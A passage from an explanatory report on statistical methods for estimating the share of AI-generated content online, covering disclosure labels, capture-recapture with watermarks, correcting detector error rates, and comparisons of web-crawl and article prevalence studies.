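| 20% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100% | 400 | 4% |

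If the researcher knows only that *c* is between 0.1 and 0.4, the prevalence could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Collecting a million posts would barely narrow that range, because it would only measure the labelled share more precisely. The researcher would need better information about *c*. Mistakes about *c* matter most when it is low. Halving it from 0.2 adds 2,000 AI posts to the estimate, while doubling it removes 1,000.

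The labelled and unlabelled posts must come from a single sample. If the researcher found the 400 labelled posts by searching for #madewithai and collected the other 9,600 separately, the 4% would only reflect how many posts the researcher collected each way.

### Estimating the rate from the posts themselves

Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by assuming that the labelled items are a random selection of all the positives. They train a classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones. An item that is certainly positive should get a score equal to *c*, because that is its chance of having a label. The average score of labelled items that the classifier didn't see in training is therefore an estimate of *c*. In a simulation where *c* was 0.2, they got an estimate of 0.193 from 20 such items.

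Suppose 200 of the 10,000 posts have a flaw that only AI produces, such as street signs in meaningless letters, and 40 of those 200 carry a disclosure. The labelling rate among them is 20%. If authors disclose at random, the rate is also 20% for the other AI posts, and the prevalence estimate is correct.

But authors don't disclose at random. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the more obviously positive examples may be the ones that get labelled. Someone whose picture is full of nonsense lettering has little to lose by admitting that AI made it. If 80 of the 200 flawed posts carried a disclosure, the researcher would estimate *c* at 40% and prevalence at 10%, half the true figure.

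Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, offer a test of whether labels are random. In the example it would work like this:

1. Train a classifier on the 400 disclosed posts and the 9,600 others, then rank the unlabelled posts by how much they resemble the disclosed ones.
2. Add the top 1,600 to the 400, which gives 2,000 presumed AI posts.
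3. Give each of the 2,000 an artificial label with a probability of 20%, and measure how far the group with artificial labels differs from all 2,000. Repeat this many times.
4. Check whether the 400 real disclosures differ from the 2,000 by more than the artificial ones usually did.

Passing the test proves little. The number 1,600 in the second step comes from assuming a prevalence of 20%, but prevalence is what the researcher wanted to find out. The second step also selects posts that resemble disclosed ones, so the comparison leaves out any kind of AI post that nobody discloses.

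*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) uses text known to be human-written as the labelled class instead of relying on disclosures. The method looks for a rule that classifies all of this text as human while classifying as little of the unlabelled text as human as possible. On scientific abstracts that a model had rewritten to evade detection, it caught 93.3% of the AI text, compared with 27.0% for the commercial detector Pangram. However, the known human text must resemble the human text in the unlabelled group, and older writing may not. When human writing has changed, the method uses known AI text as the labelled class instead.

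### When some AI posts are more likely to carry a label

An overall labelling rate of 20% can hide large differences. The 2,000 AI posts might consist of three kinds:

| Kind of post | AI posts | Disclosed | Labelling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists' AI art | 600 | 270 | 45% |
| Adverts and product pictures | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Clips made to pass as real | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |

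A researcher who measured the labelling rate in a forum for AI art would get 45%, and dividing 4% by 0.45 would put prevalence at only 9%. Dividing the disclosures for each kind of content by that kind's own labelling rate gives the correct total, but the rate is hardest to measure where labels are rarest. If the researcher knows only that between 1% and 3% of the fake clips carry a disclosure, and finds ten disclosures, there could be between about 330 and 1,000 fake clips.

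Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, automate this division. Their program sorts the labelled items into clusters, estimates how many unlabelled items are similar to those in each cluster, and adds up the results. They warn that it may underestimate the total if some hidden positives resemble none of the labelled ones. With only ten disclosed clips, the program might not form a cluster for them, and its estimate of the total might be nearer 1,400 than 2,000.

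The labelling rate depends on the tool. In the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled all seven uploads made with Gemini but only one of the seven made with Kling. If users switched from Gemini to Kling, platform labels would become rarer without any drop in AI content. The default settings for crediting AI tools in commits can also change quickly. Horikawa and colleagues note that the code editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting the AI assistant Copilot in three consecutive releases.

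What people appear to use AI for can depend on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents. They also used an existing collection of pull requests, which are changes proposed for a project's maintainers to accept or reject. Agents that worked through pull requests seemed mostly to add features, while those that committed code directly seemed mostly to do maintenance. A study of pull requests alone would therefore give a skewed picture of what people use AI for.

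The effect of motive is harder to measure, because people with a strong reason to hide AI use also try to make it hard to recognise. An August 2025 audit by AI Forensics, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, looked at so-called agentic AI accounts on TikTok. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts, another 12% had a disclosure in the caption, and TikTok had labelled 1%. The overall rate is slightly lower than the roughly 50% that AI Forensics found in TikTok search results two months earlier, but the two samples are too different to show that motive explains the gap.

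### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and fishing again. If one fish in five in the second catch has a tag, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the lake's fish. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that tags are unnecessary when each catch produces a list of identifiable individuals, because merging the lists shows who appears on both.

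Suppose the researcher can also check all 10,000 posts for a watermark and finds it in 600, of which 120 have a disclosure as well. The estimated number of AI posts is

400 × 600 / 120 = 2,000.

The watermarked posts act as the second catch. Of the 600, 120 carry a disclosure, so the researcher can work out without a survey that *c* must be about 20%.

| | Watermark | No watermark |
|---|---|---|
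| Disclosed | 120 | 280 |
| Not disclosed | 480 | Unknown |

The two lists contain 880 different posts, and an estimated 280 × 480 / 120 = 1,120 posts are on neither list, for a total of 2,000. Allowing for chance in the size of the overlap, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 1,730 to 2,270.

The calculation assumes that an AI post with a watermark is as likely to carry a disclosure as one without, which is often untrue. A design agency that discloses its AI use may also use a generator that adds watermarks and post the files unedited, while someone making fake news clips avoids both. If posts from the same people or tools tend to appear on both lists, the overlap might be 240 instead of 120. The estimate would then be 400 × 600 / 240 = 1,000, half the true number. The confidence interval would also shrink to about 940 to 1,060, making the wrong estimate look more precise.

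Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. If people who disclose mostly use AI for light editing, which leaves a faint watermark, the overlap might be only 60, which would give an estimate of 4,000. Two lists alone aren't enough to detect either problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, quotes a warning that neither independence nor an equal chance of being listed "can be directly tested".

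Coding agents provide real lists of this kind. In an archive snapshot from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits that named Claude Code's account as the author. Adding commits whose messages credited Claude brought the total to 850,157, with 21,971 on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about 1.08 million commits, including roughly 230,000 that neither search found. But the same tool leaves both traces, and a user who doesn't want to reveal AI use can remove both, so the true total is probably higher. Khosravani and Mockus treat their combined count as a minimum.

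Their comparison of commits with pull requests has the opposite problem. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, and the reverse was true of Claude Code. Pooling all agents and applying the formula to such lists would give a total that is far too high. Estimating each tool separately helps if the lists are independent within a tool. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for these estimates, makes the same point about hospital lists that depend on each other overall but may be independent within one location.

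### Which labels depend on one another

The table covers the labels from earlier sections. "Too low" means the overlap is larger than chance would produce, so the formula underestimates the total.

| Pair of labels | What connects them | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Platform label and C2PA metadata or IPTC tag | The platform reads the metadata and adds a label | Too low |
| C2PA metadata and image watermark | Some generators, such as Gemini, add both | Too low |
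| Caption disclosure and creator's platform label | People who are open about AI tend to do both | Too low |
| Agent as commit author and credit in the commit message | The same tool writes both | Too low |
| Author's disclosure and text watermark | Disclosures often cover light editing, which watermarks tend to miss | Probably too high |
| Author's disclosure and community note | People write notes mostly about posts that mislead, and few of those admit AI use | Too high |
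| Two providers' text watermarks | Most texts come from one provider | Far too high |

Both lists must also count the same thing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) compared traces of coding agents with Pangram's verdicts on the introductory documents of 197 software projects. In 31 projects, there were traces of an agent but the document seemed human-written. Both results can be right, since a programmer may use AI for the code and write the introduction by hand. The small overlap wouldn't mean that many AI projects were hidden.

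Copying between lists is the most damaging form of dependence. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied lists of people in England with serious drug problems, taken from treatment, arrest and probation records. Courts and police can refer people to treatment, so someone may be on a second list only because they were on the first. They compare this to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second.

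The same thing happens when a platform labels a post because of its metadata. Suppose 600 AI posts have C2PA metadata and 400 have a platform label. Creators added 200 of the labels, 60 of them to posts with metadata. The platform added the other 200 after reading the metadata. The overlap is 260, so the formula gives an estimate of 400 × 600 / 260, or about 920 AI posts. Counting only the creators' labels gives 200 × 600 / 60 = 2,000.

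Jones and colleagues recommend recording referrals and dates so that researchers can remove such cases. TikTok's labels make this at least partly possible because they show who applied them. On YouTube, researchers should avoid pairing platform labels with metadata.

A third list allows some checks for dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But extra lists don't remove the need for an assumption. The English records contained 192,551 people, and Jones and colleagues fitted four statistical models that matched the counts perfectly. The models' estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Following the usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible.

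### Setting bounds on dependence

When the two lists may not be independent, a researcher can report a range instead of a single total. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) expresses dependence as an odds ratio. Here it compares the odds of a watermark among disclosed AI posts with the odds among undisclosed ones. A value of 1 means the lists are independent, and a value above 1 means posts on one list are more likely to be on the other.

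In the example with an overlap of 240, the lists contain 760 different posts: 240 on both, 160 only disclosed and 360 only watermarked. The total is

760 + odds ratio × (160 × 360 / 240) = 760 + 240 × odds ratio.

If the researcher thinks the odds ratio is between 1 and 6, the total is between 1,000 and 2,200. The true odds ratio is about 5.2, which gives a total of 2,000. The lower end assumes only that having one label doesn't make the other less likely, so it is often the most defensible part of the result. The upper end depends on how much dependence between the labels the researcher considers plausible, and the report should state that limit and the reason for it.

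### What a reference set can test

Researchers can test some of these assumptions with files they generated. To find out how much platform labels depend on metadata, they can upload the same files with and without it and compare the labelling rates. They can also edit watermarked texts to see which kinds of editing leave the watermark detectable. But their own uploads can't show how often other authors disclose AI use, because the researchers decide whether to disclose it.

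Working out what the labels miss requires a reference set of AI posts by other people, found without using disclosures or watermarks. Hidden instructions can identify AI-generated reviews or survey answers, and expert judges can identify AI-generated social media posts. Suppose a reference set contains 100 such posts. Twelve have both a disclosure and a watermark, eight have only a disclosure, 18 have only a watermark and 62 have neither. If the labels were independent, about six posts would have both (20% of 30%), so the set shows that the labels are dependent, which the lists of disclosed and watermarked posts could not show on their own.

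The researcher can then skip the overlap formula. Of the 100 posts in the reference set, 38 have at least one label, and the two lists contain 760 different posts, so the estimated total is 760 / 0.38 = 2,000. With only 100 reference posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,600 to 2,600.

This estimate holds only if the 100 posts are typical of all the AI posts in the collection, which no reference set can test for posts that nobody can identify. If the judges recognised only careless fakes, and careless people also disclose more often, the 38% labelling rate would be too high and the total of 2,000 too low. Sorting posts by topic or tool helps only with differences that the researcher can observe. An author's reason for not disclosing is usually missing from the data, and Teisseyre and colleagues point out that when labelling depends on missing variables, researchers can't model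 it unless they obtain those variables.

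## Estimating how much content is AI-generated

Most large prevalence studies run a detector on a big sample instead of using labels. They report the share it flags, sometimes after correcting for its mistakes. In studies from 2026, estimates of the AI share of English web text range from 10% to 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted.

### New items, existing items and views

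Estimates of how much music is AI-generated depend on whether they count uploads or streams. The streaming service Deezer, which runs its own AI detector, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*. But AI music gets only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, which usually means bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If the same share is still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up less than 0.5% of all streams.

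The figure for streams partly reflects Deezer's policy of leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations. A service that recommended them could have the same share of AI uploads but a much larger share of AI streams.

Another measure is the share of users who have fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% do, although 74% think they have none. A company deciding how many uploads to screen needs the share of uploads, while a musician worried about losing listeners needs the share of streams.

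The share also depends on when the items were published. The Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 English web pages from July 2026, and on 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before the release, so the two figures are consistent if a little over a quarter of all pages were published after it. However, only 10% to 15% of pages include a publication date in their code. The 35% covers only dated pages, which are probably more often articles and blog posts than shop or contact pages.

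The AI-generated share of all existing items can keep growing after the share among new items has levelled off. Suppose a blog has 300 human-written posts and adds 100 a year, half of them AI-generated. The AI-generated share of the whole blog is 12.5% after one year, 20% after two and 25% after three.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of items that a detector flags includes AI items it caught and human items it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the prevalence, then

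flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, named after a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 17.6% of 10,000 posts. The prevalence is

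(0.176 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.156 / 0.78 = 20%.

The detector caught 1,600 of the 2,000 AI posts and wrongly flagged 160 of the 8,000 human ones.

Suppose the researcher tested the detector only on posts whose authors disclosed AI use. If those posts are easier to detect, as in the first section's example, the estimated sensitivity might be 0.95. The formula then gives 0.156 / 0.93 = 16.8%, which undercounts the AI posts by about 320. This corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw 17.6%, and collecting more posts wouldn't help, because the error comes from the sensitivity estimate.

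A small test set also adds uncertainty, even if it is representative. If the researcher measured the sensitivity of 0.80 on 100 AI posts, the true value could plausibly be between 0.71 and 0.87, which would put the prevalence between 18% and 23%. Random variation in the sample of 10,000 posts adds less than one percentage point of uncertainty in either direction.

A detector's specificity matters most when AI content is rare. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector and ran it on about 2.4 million posts from three sites. In their latest data, from 2024, it flagged 37.0% of articles on the blogging site Medium, 39.0% of answers on Quora and 2.5% of comments on Reddit. It wrongly flagged 1.8%, 1.4% and 1.7% of human-written text from the same sites. If its sensitivity is 0.98, roughly its accuracy in their tests, correcting for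 its errors lowers Medium's figure only slightly, to 36.6%, but cuts Reddit's to 0.8%. About two-thirds of the flagged Reddit comments were therefore probably human-written.

Researchers can measure specificity on old text, but sensitivity is harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a study that used essays from before ChatGPT to check the false positives of two commercial detectors. The researchers couldn't meaningfully estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which applicants had used AI. Even without a sensitivity estimate, the formula gives a minimum prevalence if sensitivity is set to 1, its highest possible value. In the example, the minimum is 0.156 / 0.98 = 15.9%.

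### Five million web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies this kind of correction to the whole crawlable web, and is probably the most careful estimate so far. The pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves copies of publicly accessible web pages about once a month. Adam Visokay, Tyler McCormick and their co-authors proceeded as follows:

1. They took 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 and drew about 20,000 domains from each. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that is high for sites that many well-linked sites link to, and sampled the top group in full.
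2. They drew random pages from each domain and kept those with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. This gave them 5.1 million pages.
3. They ran Open Pangram, a free model from the maker of the commercial detector Pangram, on every page. They also ran Binoculars, which judges how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, on pages containing English.
4. They used the 30 crawls from before 2022 as a control, treating nearly every flagged page in them as a false positive.
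5. They estimated sensitivity from existing collections of text of known origin.
6. They corrected for errors separately for each combination of language, length, type of domain and PageRank group, then weighted the results by how many pages each group has on the web.

They estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It varied widely between groups:

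| Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .edu domains | 6.1% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Most-linked domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked domains | 27.5% |

If people mostly visit well-linked sites, less than 23.6% of the text they see is AI-generated. If visitors followed links at random, the least-linked domains would get about 21% of visits, although they hold 38% of pages. Weighting each group of domains by its share of visits would put the AI share of visits between 16% and 21%.

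The team set Open Pangram's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human text in the test collections, but the control crawls showed a higher error rate on real web pages. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether the flagged pages were early AI texts, the team ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

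They also avoided a mistake much like the one with disclosed posts by leaving out one test collection. Open Pangram's developers had trained it on part of that collection, so it did almost perfectly on the rest. Without the collection, its measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Using the higher figure would have made the prevalence estimate about 20% too low.

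The estimate for pages without English is the weakest. Only one test collection covered other languages, and its AI text came from 2023-era models. Open Pangram caught 36% of that text, while Pangram 4 caught 71%. When measured sensitivity is as low as Open Pangram's, the estimate depends heavily on the sensitivity value used. If a detector flagged 7% of pages and had a specificity of 0.99, the estimated prevalence would be 17% with a sensitivity of 0.363 but 9% with 0.708.

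### What the interval leaves out

The narrow interval of 22.9% to 24.4% accounts for sampling error and some uncertainty about the detectors' error rates, but it assumes that those rates changed only once, at the start of 2022.

Flags alone can't show whether a detector's error rates have stayed the same. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 flagged 5% of pages in 2021, all by mistake, and 30% in 2026. The share of pages that were AI-generated in 2026 would be 29% if the error rates were unchanged, 20% if the false positive rate had risen to 15% because people now write more like chatbots, and 38% if sensitivity had dropped to 0.70 because newer models are harder to detect.

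The team tested how much their estimate depends on assuming a single change in specificity. In 14 alternative versions of the model that kept the single change, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no change, it was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot that let specificity change gradually, the estimate was between 9% and 22%, depending on how quickly specificity could change, and AI text seemed to be declining by the end of the period. A decline is hard to believe when AI use was growing, but the data couldn't rule it out.

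The estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, adds little. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of AI text in the test collections, but the model's estimate of its sensitivity on web pages in the control period is only about 5%. In the most recent crawls, it flagged just 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. This drop in sensitivity also shows that a detector's results on test collections may not carry over to real pages. Nobody has a labelled set of AI-written web pages to check whether Open Pangram has the same problem.

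Another reason the interval is probably too narrow is that the model does not account for similarities between pages on the same site. Such pages tend to resemble each other, so 50 pages from one site contain less information than 50 pages from different sites. Including a separate term for each of the 505,974 domains would have taken too much computing. The team expects the omission to have little effect on the group estimates, partly because most domains contributed only a few pages.

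The result also doesn't cover text that Common Crawl can't reach or that is too short to count, such as pages behind logins, content inside apps, posts on many large social media platforms, and individual comments and reviews.

### Why other estimates of web text disagree

Two other studies measured new content only. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the date the archive first saved them.

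| Study | Text measured | What counts as AI | Corrected for detector errors? | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Existing pages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Any AI-generated or AI-edited text that the detector recognises | Yes | 23.6% (English only: 32.8%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages, July 2026 | A detector score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | No | 10% |
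| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph AI-generated or AI-assisted | No | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | More than half of the article | No | 49.9% |

Graphite has the strictest definition but the highest figure, so its sample must explain the difference. Graphite kept only articles and list-style posts with a publication date and "article" markup, which is code that identifies the type of page to search engines. The sample would therefore exclude pages such as a bakery's opening hours or a town council's minutes. Site owners who add this markup often want search traffic, so they probably have more reason than most to publish cheap AI articles.

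The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the web-crawl study found that growth had sped up. Both can be right because, as with the blog, the AI share of existing pages keeps rising as new pages accumulate.

The gap between the two studies of existing pages is harder to explain. The web-crawl study's figure for English-only pages, 32.8%, is more than three times Pew's 10%. Part of the reason is that the web-crawl study excluded pages with little text, about 42% of pages in the archive. If none of those pages contained AI text, the figure for all English-only pages would be about 19%. The team estimates that its detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages and says this range "brackets" Pew's result, although 10% is below the range.

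The cutoff probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. Both studies used Open Pangram, but Pew Research Center chose a cutoff that made its results match those of the commercial Pangram 3.3. At that cutoff, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the web-crawl study flagged 4.5% of its English-only control pages. A stricter cutoff also misses more AI text, and Pew didn't correct for what it missed.

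Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two detectors agreed on 96%. Detectors that each flag only a few pages will agree on most pages by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61.

Pew also points out that its 35% for pages published after ChatGPT matches the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because Pew's figure covers dated pages from between November 2022 and July 2026, while theirs covers pages that were new in mid-2025. They also judged each page only by its longest paragraph, so a page with a long AI-written introduction and several shorter human-written paragraphs would count as AI, and the reverse would count as human.

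Graphite measured its detectors' errors but didn't use them to correct its result. The three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed an average of 1.1% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated. Correcting for those rates lowers the estimated share of AI articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite generated its test articles with simple prompts and didn't edit them. If the detectors caught only 80% of real AI articles, the true share would be about 62%. Graphite's data also can't show whether AI articles levelled off or publishers became better at disguising them.

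All four studies used a version of Pangram, and only Graphite gave other detectors equal weight. If Pangram misses some kind of AI text, all four studies probably miss it too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Estimating from the words of a whole corpus

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced a method that estimates the share of AI-generated text in a whole collection from how often certain words appear, without classifying individual documents. Researchers have used it mainly on scientific text.

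Suppose the word "intricate" appears in 1% of abstracts that people wrote and 11% of abstracts that a model wrote. In a new collection it appears in 3%. If a share *α* of the new abstracts came from the model, then

0.03 = *α* × 0.11 + (1 − *α*) × 0.01,

which gives *α* = 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%. This is the correction formula again, with the word as a very poor detector that has a sensitivity of 0.11 and a specificity of 0.99. The real method uses many words at once, specifically adjectives, and finds the value of *α* that makes the observed words most likely. A poor detector is good enough because the collection is large, but nobody could use the method to accuse a particular author.

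The method depends on an estimate of how people would write without AI, which varies by type of text. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used it to examine arXiv's decision in October 2025 to restrict unpublished review, survey and position papers in computer science. arXiv had attributed the decision to a rise in AI-generated papers. They first tested the method on papers from 2020 to 2022. It estimated that AI had written 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the others, while Pangram flagged none. People who write reviews probably already used many of the adjectives that are common in AI-generated text.

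Elazar and Antoniak treated these results as false positives and applied the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. The table compares the corrected estimates with the share of papers that Pangram flagged. Both methods used only titles and abstracts.

| Computer science papers | Word method, 2023 | Word method, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
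| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show a steep rise in AI use and a higher share among reviews. But the word method gives the higher figure for 2023 and the lower one for 2025, so it shows slower growth.

Lists of words that AI models tend to overuse may become less useful for estimating AI-generated content as models change their vocabulary. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 such words, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The words appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in early 2026. Over the same two years, em dashes became twice as common, and the share of .com pages that Open Pangram flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Someone relying only on the 27 words would have concluded that AI writing stopped spreading in 2024.

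The arXiv figures also show why a share should be reported with the total it's taken from. AI use was more common in reviews, but computer scientists publish far more papers of other kinds. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that almost six times as many non-review papers as reviews were AI-generated, and the new restriction doesn't affect non-review papers.

### What a count of disclosures would have shown

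Counting only disclosed content would have produced much lower figures. In the audit of American newspapers, for example, the detector flagged 9% of articles, but probably only about 0.3% were both flagged and disclosed.

The difference is far larger on the open web. Originality.ai's phrase search found disclosures on 278 domains in June 2026, while Common Crawl's link data covers roughly 90 million. Judging by these disclosures alone, AI text would seem almost absent from the web. Even a thousand times as many domains with disclosures would be only 0.3% of the total.

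Text watermarks wouldn't have helped with the August 2026 crawl either, because Claude's and ChatGPT's came too late.

Disclosures don't always give a much lower count. In Fourie's sample of economics papers, almost 90% as many papers disclosed AI use as were flagged, but the two groups overlapped little. A researcher who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that the two methods agree.

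## Testing a detector when the labels are incomplete

Correcting a prevalence estimate requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers often measure both on posts with public labels, because those are the easiest to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, AI generated 2,000, and authors disclosed 400 of those. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. We assume for now that it catches disclosed and undisclosed AI posts equally well.

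| | AI, disclosed | AI, undisclosed | Human-made | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 1,280 | 160 | 1,760 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 320 | 7,840 | 8,240 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The researcher can only tell the 400 disclosed posts from the other 9,600. If they count all 9,600 as human-made, the detector seems to raise 1,440 false alarms (1,280 undisclosed AI-generated posts plus 160 human-made ones). The apparent false positive rate is 15%, when the true rate is 2%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are AI-generated, seems to be 18% (320 of 1,760), when it is 91% (1,600 of 1,760).

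This mistake makes good detectors look worse than bad ones, so a researcher who chose the detector with the fewest apparent false alarms would choose the weakest. A perfect detector would flag all 2,000 AI posts and nothing else, but the researcher would record 1,600 false alarms, a rate of 17%. A detector with the same specificity that caught only half of the AI posts would appear to have a rate of 10%.

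The researcher could correct the error if they knew what share of the unlabelled posts came from AI. Here that share is one in six, so the true false positive rate is (0.15 − 0.80/6) / (5/6) = 2%. But a researcher who guessed one in eight would get 5.7%, and this share is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

The other mistake, as in the first section's example, is to measure sensitivity only on the disclosed posts. Suppose these are easier to recognise, so the detector catches 380 of the 400 disclosed posts (95%) but only 1,220 of the 1,600 undisclosed ones (76%). Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, well below the confidence interval from the disclosed posts (about 92% to 97%).

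### Labels that come from another detector

Some labels come from a detector, such as those that a platform's classifier adds to posts. A new detector trained on these labels will tend to miss the same kinds of AI posts as the classifier. Testing it on more of the platform's posts won't reveal the problem, because the test also counts the AI posts that the classifier missed as human-made.

Community Notes on X can also lead to circular tests. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted images with notes into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned, meaning real pictures with a false story attached. Each label came from a majority vote between keywords in the note and two readings by Google's Gemma 3 model, which was given the note, the post and the image. The paper then tested six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images and the same number of miscaptioned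 ones. The six included Gemma 3 itself, which detected the most AI images (70%), and Grok, which some people had consulted before writing their notes.

The circularity probably affected the results only a little. Gemma 3 saw only the image during the test, and only about 9% of the notes on AI images name a particular AI model. The team also checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of the AI labels and 92% of the miscaptioned ones. Even if every disagreement meant an image belonged in the other group, correcting the labels would raise the sensitivity of GPT-5-mini, the most accurate system, only from 55% to about 59%. A bigger limitation is that every AI image in the test had already been recognised by somebody on X.

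Checking one commercial detector against another does not show which is wrong when they disagree. In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, GPTZero disagreed with 22% of Pangram's "AI" verdicts. For each of those articles, either GPTZero missed AI-generated text or Pangram raised a false alarm.

Agreement between detectors is also weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared its main detector, Open Pangram, with Pangram 4 from the same company. On RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts. If a researcher used Open Pangram's flags as ground truth, they would estimate Pangram 4's sensitivity at 96%, but it caught about 87% of all the AI texts.

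The team left Pangram 4 out of its prevalence estimate because it would have largely duplicated the evidence from Open Pangram. It kept Binoculars, which works differently. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But they still tended to miss the same AI texts, with a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, compared with 0.43 for the two Pangram versions.

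Choosing detectors from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found that four general-purpose AI models from different developers made highly correlated judgements, so combining them helped very little.

### Detectors that learn a watermark or a file format

Sometimes all the AI files in a training set share a feature unrelated to how AI content looks or sounds. A detector may learn that feature, and if the AI files in the test set share it too, the test won't reveal the problem.

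In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) showed this with synthetic speech. They trained two copies of the same detector on a standard collection of real and fake recordings. For one copy, they first added an inaudible watermark called PerTh to every fake. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged.

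| Test recordings | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes watermarked, real speech not | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| No watermarks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech watermarked, fakes not | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The detector trained on watermarked fakes looks almost perfect in the first row because it had mostly learned to find the watermark. At its normal threshold, it flagged 58% of real recordings as fake when they carried a watermark.

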